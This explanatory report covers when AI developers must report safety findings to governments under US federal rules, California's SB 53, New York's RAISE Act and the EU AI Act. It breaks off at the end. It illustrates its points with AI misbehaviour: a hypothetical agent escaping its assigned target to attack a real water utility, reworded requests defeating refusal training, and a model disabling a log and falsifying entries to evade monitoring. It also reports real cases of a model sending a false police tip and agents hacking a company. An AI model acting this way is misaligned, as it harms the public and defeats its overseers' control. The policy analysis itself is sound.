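# When AI Developers Must Report Safety Findings to Governments, and What Changes When Findings Are Shared Abroad

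## What a duty to report consists of

A duty to report safety findings requires a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a government what it has learned about the dangers of its models. The duty can come from a statute, a regulator's rule, an executive order or a contract. A safety finding is any technical fact that bears on serious harm from a model, whether or not the harm has happened. For example, a developer might find that its model can help someone build a weapon, or that a thief has copied the model. The developer usually learns these facts first because its staff test the model before release.

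Duties to report AI safety findings are new and still uncommon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, records 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of serious-incident report, and 78 cases where it confirmed that no such provision exists. The United States has no single federal law aimed at developers of highly capable AI, according to a September 2026 explainer from the news outlet CNA.

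California's and New York's reporting laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This number, called training compute, is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. It is only a proxy for danger, though, since a model trained with fewer operations may have the same dangerous skill. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

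### Four kinds of finding

A government may want to hear about a dangerous capability found in testing, a safeguard that failed, a near miss, or an incident that harmed someone. The same problem can take each of these forms in turn.

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, meaning a model with software tools that let it act on its own towards a goal. In March the agent breaks into a practice copy of a water utility's control system. The developer now has an evaluation result, a fact about what the model can do, but nothing has gone wrong. In April an outside evaluator (a separate organisation that tests the developer's models) finds that a few reworded requests get past the training that should make the model refuse such work. A safeguard has now failed, though only in a test. In May, while attacking the practice copy again, the agent finds an internet connection that someone left open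 and starts probing a real utility. An engineer cuts it off before it gets in. On 1 June the agent finds another open connection while nobody is watching, and a town loses its water for six hours.

The model had the same ability in March as in June. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would call the March and April findings hazards, meaning conditions of the system that can lead to an incident when the system interacts with the outside world. They use "incident" only for events, and divide incidents into near misses, which could have caused harm, and harm events, which did.

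US agencies distinguish incidents from near misses differently. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not an outside party is harmed. Under that definition, the May episode was an incident because the agent had left its assigned target. It would have been a near miss if an engineer had closed the open connection just before the agent used it. If a hostile outsider had planted instructions that sent the agent to the real utility, the agencies would count the action as instructed, and so not as a control incident. A developer that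 has promised to report "near misses" therefore needs to know which definition applies.

### The parts of the duty

Every reporting duty must specify seven things: who must report, what triggers the report, how long the reporter has, who receives the report, what it must contain, who else may see it, and what happens if it never arrives. The US securities regulator's rule on cybersecurity incidents (SEC, 2023) covers all seven, though it was not written specifically for AI developers.

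| Part | The SEC's cybersecurity rule |
|---|---|
| Who owes it | Companies subject to US securities reporting, chiefly those with publicly traded shares |
| Trigger | A cybersecurity incident that the company determines to be material, meaning important to investors |
| Reporting clock | Four business days from that determination |
| Recipient | The SEC, through a public filing |
| Content | The incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company |
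| Confidentiality | Very little: the company may leave out technical detail that would hamper its response, and the Attorney General can delay publication on grounds of national security or public safety |
| Penalty | A missed filing is a breach of the rule, but does not by itself count as fraud under the main anti-fraud provision |

What a duty to report covers depends mostly on its trigger, the event that requires a report, and small differences in wording matter a great deal. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws on stolen personal data. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. AI laws have a similar weakness. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026),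 California and New York, for instance, count a theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. They do count some cases of a model deceiving its developer before anyone is hurt. A developer may know about the theft but never learn of the injury, which happens somewhere else and perhaps months later. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues for reporting before harm is confirmed when three conditions all hold: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result.

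Who receives a report affects how candid it will be, because a regulator can punish what it reads about. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters the people who know most from reporting. Mandatory reports usually go to regulators and mostly concern serious harm, while reports meant for learning often go to a body that cannot penalise anyone.

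Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, propose a standard template for the content of reports, so that an agency can compare them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) favours broad categories over free narrative to protect privacy, and accepts that this makes reports less detailed. Speed and completeness also conflict. Wei and Heim suggest a short first notice for severe events, with the investigation's findings to follow.

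Export law can also limit who may see a finding when the people involved come from different countries. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States, US law treats the release as an export to that person's country. This is called a "deemed export", and it may need a licence. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected person, and any foreign organisation. A developer with a foreign engineer on its test team, or a foreign evaluator under contract, may therefore face a legal question about sharing a finding with them before it reports anything to a government. The answer depends on what the finding contains. The code that made a model fail a test is more likely to be controlled than a statement that the model failed.

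### When the clock starts

A 72-hour deadline is unclear unless the rule defines when it starts. The period could start when the event occurs, when the developer discovers it, or when the developer determines that it must be reported.

In the earlier water utility example, suppose the agent gets in on 1 June. The utility knows its pumps stopped but not why, and the developer finds the cause in its logs only on 20 June. The developer's lawyers conclude on 30 June that the event meets the legal definition. A 72-hour clock that starts at the event runs out on 4 June, before the developer knows there is anything to report. If the clock starts at discovery, the report is due on 23 June. If it starts when the lawyers reach their conclusion, the report is due on 3 July.

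US law uses all of these starting points. A public company must disclose most events covered by the SEC's short-form filing within four business days of their occurrence. For cybersecurity incidents, the deadline runs from the company's determination instead, which the SEC requires "without unreasonable delay after discovery" to stop companies from putting it off. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, as the SEC described it in 2023, companies in critical sectors will have to report incidents to CISA within 72 hours of discovery, once CISA has adopted the necessary rules.

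Discovery looks like the fairest of the three starting points, but a company that monitors its models poorly discovers little. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case in which a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so even a very strict deadline counted from discovery would have shortened it by only days, and only better monitoring could have removed the rest.

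### General laws that catch some AI events

The SEC's rule already covers some incidents at AI companies. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence, on or through a company's information systems, that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. If hackers stole a public company's model weights, and the loss mattered to investors, the company would have to disclose it. The June attack on the water utility fits the definition much less well, because the natural reading is that the systems in jeopardy must be the reporting company's own. The utility might have to report the attack if it has public shareholders, but the developer whose agent did the damage might not. The developer could still have to disclose the episode for another reason, such as the cost of the lawsuits.

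Whether the rule covers a developer depends on how the developer raises money. Anthropic, for example, filed papers in October 2026 for a planned public offering of its shares. The rule may also change. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what appears to be a line-by-line SEC review of Regulation S-K, which defines a cybersecurity incident, to remove requirements the agency considers immaterial or too prescriptive.

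Breach notification laws cover more companies but fewer kinds of events. CNA reports that all 50 states have such a law, and that each requires companies to notify individuals, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. Federal statutes add similar duties in fields such as health care and finance. These laws could well have applied if the agent had copied the utility's customer records, but stopping the pumps would not have triggered them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can also act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products by concealing known dangers. That power limits what a company can claim in public, but it sets no deadline for reporting to the government.

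None of these general laws required the developer to report the March finding. It had learned that its model could break into a water system, but no data had been stolen, no customer had been injured, and the share price was quite possibly unaffected. CNA's explainer notes that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly unless one of those other triggers is present. The laws don't cover the failed safeguard in April either, so the developer could have kept both findings to itself until the town lost its water, and perhaps afterwards.

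An agreement among developers partly fills this gap. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and "capabilities of concern". The March finding seems to belong in the last category. But the agreement does not replace a duty to tell a government, and it is unclear how the companies use it.

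### The case for reporting and the case against

The example illustrates the argument from early warning, since a report in March would have given water utilities more than two months to prepare. The argument from shared learning is based on close calls, which are much more common than accidents and so provide most of the evidence about what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. A developer sees only its own close calls, but an agency that collects them from every developer can notice when the same control keeps failing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that reports narrow the gap between what companies and governments know. Some evidence suggests that mandates also change conduct. Kesari found that identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies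 had to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general, possibly because firms took more care.

However, reports take staff time at both the company and the agency, and a low threshold can overwhelm the agency. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for frontier developers, argues that near misses and false positives generally suit voluntary channels better, and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble. Reports can also leak, and a full account of how a model broke into a water system would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Companies also fear for their trade secrets, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives as a cause of under-reporting. A candid report can also expose a company to legal action because it sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor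 would find this as valuable as a safety researcher would.

Experience in aviation suggests that a reporting system can be designed to address legal exposure, at least. US aviation staff can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. Wei and Heim put the total at over two million reports since 1975. European aviation law goes further and combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. But when the US railroad regulator set up a programme similar to the American aviation one, also under NASA, only 23 of some 800 railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their technical data, would be much more willing to take part.

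The rail result is also evidence against relying on voluntary channels for everything short of harm. Under the Frontier Model Forum's alternative, the developer would decide whether to report the March, April and May findings, which were the ones that came in time to prevent the harm in June. The Forum is probably right, though, that a duty to report every anomaly would produce a lot of noise.

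## California and New York: reports to state agencies

California has required frontier developers to report some safety findings since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The changes, which Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* summarises, brought the act much closer to California's law. Many passages of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* are now identical, including the definition of the incidents developers must report.

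### Who must report

Both laws apply to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any further training the developer does on an existing model. A developer that intends to exceed the threshold is covered from the start of training, so it may have to report before the model is finished.

A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. The fines for failing to report also apply only to large developers. A start-up that has raised billions to train a model but has little revenue must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine under either act if it fails to.

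The incident must also involve a model above the threshold. If a company's biggest model is above the threshold but a smaller model below it causes the accident, neither state requires a report, though California encourages one. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, which could change the threshold. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited public comments until June 2026, but any change is up to the Legislature.

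### What counts as a critical safety incident

Both laws build on the idea of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
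- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Both laws also exclude risks from information the public could easily find elsewhere, and from lawful federal government activity.

A "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report, can take four forms:

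| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, which can be to property alone |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

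A theft of model weights or a loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, though neither law defines "loss of control". Property damage alone can also amount to a catastrophic risk materialising, but the natural reading is that the damage must exceed $1 billion.

Deception is the only category that can require a report before anyone suffers harm. The exception for tests covers only tests designed to provoke deception. If an engineer measuring how well a model plans chemical experiments discovered that the model had switched off a log and written a false entry in its place, the exception would not apply, because the test was about chemistry. The developer would have to report the episode if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, but neither law gives a way to measure that, so in practice the developer decides.

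In the earlier water utility example, the developer would have had nothing to report in March or April, when it had only test results that showed no deception. In May the agent left its assigned target, but nobody was hurt. Even the June attack, which cut off a town's water for six hours, would have to be reported only if someone was injured, the damage was enormous, or the agent had hidden its actions from the developer. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and California officials said the event fell below SB 53's threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

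The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident differently from the act's reporting rules. Its definition includes a theft of model weights that leads only to loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not change what the company must report.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer either determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has.

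Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the determination. The statute's reasonable-belief trigger is important because a company has much more control over when its lawyers reach a conclusion than over when its engineers learn the facts. The statute joins the two starting points with "or", so a company might argue that it can use the later one, but that seems risky. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to assess the reasonable-belief trigger while they investigate, rather than assume they can wait for final confirmation.

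Suppose the attack on the water utility injured someone, and the developer learned this on 20 June, when it found the cause in its logs. New York's deadline would be 23 June and California's 5 July. California's date could be disputed because SB 53 does not define discovery. If the developer's lawyers decided on 30 June that the event was a "critical safety incident", the developer could claim that it discovered the incident that day and had until 15 July to report it.

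Both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours once the developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, which may not be the office that takes ordinary reports.

This is much narrower than a general duty to warn. It applies only to critical safety incidents, which, except in cases of deception, involve harm that has already occurred. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help make a pathogen, and the developer had good reason to expect an attack, neither law would clearly require the developer to notify anyone until someone was hurt, though most developers would presumably do so anyway.

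### What the report contains and who sees it

An incident report has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model. Neither law requires the developer to explain the technical cause or what it has done to prevent a repeat. A follow-up report of the kind Wei and Heim suggest is optional in both states. New York could change this by regulation, since the RAISE Act lets the office in charge consider additional requirements, including information from after the incident. California's SB 53 provides for regulations on incident reports only to recognise equivalent federal standards.

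| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the fine | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
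| Open to public records requests | No | No |
| Who else may receive incident reports | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" |
| Anonymised annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The enacted fines are probably too small to change a large company's decision by themselves. The prospect of a public lawsuit by the attorney general may matter more.

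The public will see very little of what developers report. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may get redacted versions of California's reports. The anonymised annual summaries also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If only two or three companies report in a year, the summaries may have to be vague to keep those companies anonymous.

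Both states can pass incident reports to the federal government, but neither has to. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before they do so, while New York's office can choose whether to consider those risks. A federal agency could therefore learn of an incident late or not at all, unless the developer tells it directly. New York's wording also seems to allow the office to share reports with other states. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that a platform financial regulators already use could carry them securely.

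### Summaries of risk from internal use

Neither state requires developers to submit the evaluation results themselves. The closest requirement is a separate one that large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Internal use includes work by a company's own staff and agents with a model before its public release. Narayan points out that frontier labs often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

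The summaries are due every three months unless the developer has another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can set that schedule itself by notifying Cal OES in writing, but in New York the office must agree to it. National Law Review reports that New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

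Under this duty, a state agency could have received the March finding in the water utility example a month before the attack. This would require a large developer that treated the break-in on the practice system as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. The risk must also come from the developer's own use of the model. The danger that an agent working for the developer might attack a real utility seems to qualify, but the danger that a customer might use the model for such an attack does not.

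The duty covers "any assessment", so what a developer must report depends on what it chooses to assess. A large developer cannot avoid assessing risks from internal use altogether, because its published safety framework must describe how it assesses them, and the law requires it to follow that framework. But neither law requires particular tests or sets a standard for passing them. The state receives the developer's own summary and has no express right to see the underlying results.

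SB 53 limits access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Its provision for sharing reports with the federal government covers incident reports and employees' reports, but does not mention the summaries. New York's law expressly allows its office to pass on both incident reports and summaries, so the same summary could be shared more widely by New York than by California.

### What developers must publish

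Findings about a released model appear in a public transparency report. Both laws require developers to publish one before or at the time of release, and again when they substantially modify the model. Smaller frontier developers can publish a basic report that covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include all this in a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model.

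The utility could have learned of the March finding from a transparency report, but only if the developer had released the model and judged the result relevant to catastrophic risk. Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not count as release. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

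Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This objection is especially strong for incident reports, because if a developer wrongly decides that an event doesn't qualify, the state may never learn about it.

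### Employees who report

When a company keeps a finding to itself, its employees may be the only other people who know about it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and may not punish them for doing so. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

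An employee could therefore report the March finding before anyone was hurt, if it seemed dangerous enough, even though the company had no duty to report it as an incident. If the company retaliates and the employee sues, the employee must first show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter.

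This chapter covers only employees, so it does not protect contractors, freelance testers or the staff of outside evaluators. Some of these people may know more about a model's dangerous abilities than most of the developer's employees do. An evaluator whose contract forbids disclosure cannot rely on SB 53 to set the contract aside. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who do not qualify, such as an engineer on a product team who notices a problem.

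The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so people who work on frontier models in New York must rely on the state's other laws for whistleblower protection.

### Foreign developers and work done abroad

New York's law applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. The law would seem to require incident reports from a French or Chinese developer that offers a frontier model to New Yorkers. It might also require them from one that only publishes its model's weights, if someone else runs the model in New York. The definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require the harm to happen in the state, so if the model injured someone in Japan, the developer would apparently have to report it to New York within 72 hours.

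SB 53 has no such clause on territorial scope and defines a frontier developer as any person above the computing threshold, wherever that person is. California's courts generally presume that state laws do not govern conduct entirely outside the state, so a foreign company with no staff, customers or computers in California would have a good argument that SB 53 does not apply to it. Both states would also find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

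The California and New York laws both count affiliates' revenue when determining whether a developer is large, but neither specifies whether an affiliate's knowledge counts as the developer's own. If the London subsidiary of a Californian developer discovered that a model had deceived its monitors, the developer could argue that the reporting period began only when the subsidiary told it. A regulator would probably answer that a company can't delay a report by keeping its safety team in another country.

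Neither law restricts or requires sharing information with foreign employees, evaluators or governments, though federal export law still applies. Both laws would allow a developer to tell a foreign government first, but it would still have to file in California and New York. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own, but neither has a similar arrangement for foreign rules.

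The laws are less clear about what the states themselves may send abroad. California's list of recipients does not include foreign governments. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" might include them, since the act does not define it. The act exempts shared reports from New York's public records law, but that exemption would not bind a foreign agency that received one.

New York will get some information about foreign ownership. All large developers that operate there must file a disclosure statement, and those that are privately held must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company.

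### How the states have put the laws into effect

California's reporting system has been open since the law's early days, but outsiders know little about how it works in practice. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, where members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' submissions but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The first annual summary, due from January 2027, should show roughly how many reports have arrived.

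The most detailed outside study is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to check. Some of the choices it aims to guide are basic, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. *Trust but Verify* argues that early decisions will shape the system for years, though it seems late for these questions to be open ten months after the law took effect.

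Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but conclude that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want stronger institutions for evaluating models. They are close to the people they advise, and one has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic. This closeness probably makes the study better informed about implementation but less independent than an outside audit would be.

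California has begun to respond to the concern about verification. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to speed up two new laws, SB 813 on independent organisations that verify AI safety and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the order also asked experts to consider a wider definition of "critical safety incident". The experts' November recommendations included broader incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

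New York is setting up its system shortly before developers must start using it. DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Large developers must register through its new portal by 1 January 2027, and their fees will pay for the office. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*). If New York fills these posts, it will have more people able to question a company's account than SB 53 originally gave California.

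SB 315, a similar Illinois law that adds independent audits, will take effect at the start of 2027. A developer that operates in all three states will need to track three sets of rules for what may be the same incident.

### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration opposes this patchwork and wants a single federal law instead. IAPP reports that shortly before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, the White House issued an executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law or the Constitution already bars the state from acting, so an executive order cannot do it alone. In late November 2026, National Law Review was still advising developers to be ready for New York's law on 1 January.

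Congress could also replace the state duties with a federal version. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as the model, quoting Newsom's own assessment that the law "does a little, not enough". If Congress instead barred states from regulating frontier developers without creating a federal duty to report, governments would no longer receive the reports that state laws require.

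Both state laws already let the state recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead. If it chooses them and fails to meet them, it breaks state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on it. New York would still require a copy of each incident report at the same time as federal authorities receive theirs, but California would not, so Cal OES could stop hearing about incidents directly.

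A federal contract can also override California's reporting duty without any action by Congress. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract forbade a developer to disclose how a model had failed, and the failure was also a critical safety incident, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the incident to California. The RAISE Act has no such exception, so the developer might still have to report to New York.

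## The European Union: reports to the AI Office

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the California and New York laws, and it gives the regulator more information about them, some of it before release. Developers send most of this information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises general-purpose models. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

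### Models with systemic risk

The duty to report incidents applies to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under the Act's definition, the risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through products other companies build on the model.

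The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's incident rules but neither state's. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

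The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The notice can fall due before training ends because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance, according to the recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page. If a developer committed its computers on 1 February to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 February, perhaps months before anyone could test the model. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold but need not describe any danger, so it is mainly useful to the AI Office for identifying models to watch.

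That list may become too long to be useful. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. In a statement published with the code in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or let developers contest the presumption quickly.

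### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the Act (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) requires the developer to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The developer must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The article doesn't set a deadline in days.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists:

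- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than the American ones in most respects. Property damage must be serious but need not exceed $1 billion, and a breach of discrimination law could qualify without any physical harm. But the list has no equivalent of the American category for deception. If a model switched off a log and falsified an entry, and nothing else happened, the developer might have to report it to California but would probably not have to file an incident report with the EU.

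The attack in the water utility example is hard to classify. It cut off a town's water for six hours, which is a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but the water came back, so a developer could argue that the disruption was reversible. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had wrecked the pumps. If residents fell seriously ill, the developer would have to report the harm to their health even if the disruption was reversible.

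### Deadlines under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Independent experts wrote this voluntary code for the Commission, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its Safety and Security chapter (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm. The last column shows when it would fall in the water utility example, where the developer learned from the logs on 20 June that its agent had played a role.

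| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 June |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days | 25 June |
| A death | 10 days | 30 June |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 5 July |

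Infrastructure failures may have the shortest deadline because they can still be spreading when the report arrives. All four periods start on the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must also report if it suspects the link "with reasonable likelihood". It therefore cannot wait for its lawyers to classify the event, which in the example they did on 30 June. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define the term.

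The Code commits signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, so that poor monitoring does not delay the report. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report problems. In the example, the developer could have read about the town's water supply in the news on 2 June, though it might not have suspected that its own agent was involved.

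The five-day category has a weaker legal basis than the others because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, the Act's definitions override the Code's own. If a copy of a developer's weights were stolen and no further harm followed, the developer could therefore argue that no serious incident had occurred. The AI Office could answer that the theft of an asset worth billions is serious harm to property, and that signatories accepted a deadline for this kind of event. Even so, the EU's rules make the regulator more likely to learn of a theft early than California's or New York's do, because both states require a death or injury first.

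The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the developer's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved when the developer has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the remaining systemic risk. The final report is due within 60 days after that. If the developer filed its first report on 22 June and resolved the incident on 1 August, it would have to send an update by 20 July and the final report by 30 September.

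The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed, plus any related pattern of near misses. Neither American state requires this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, so the analysis is still the developer's own.

Signatories recognise in the Code that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm network act legal compares this principle to EU data protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether it will hold in practice. The principle is not a safe harbour, because it does not stop the Commission from using a report as evidence that the developer neglected its other duties.

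### What signing the Code changes

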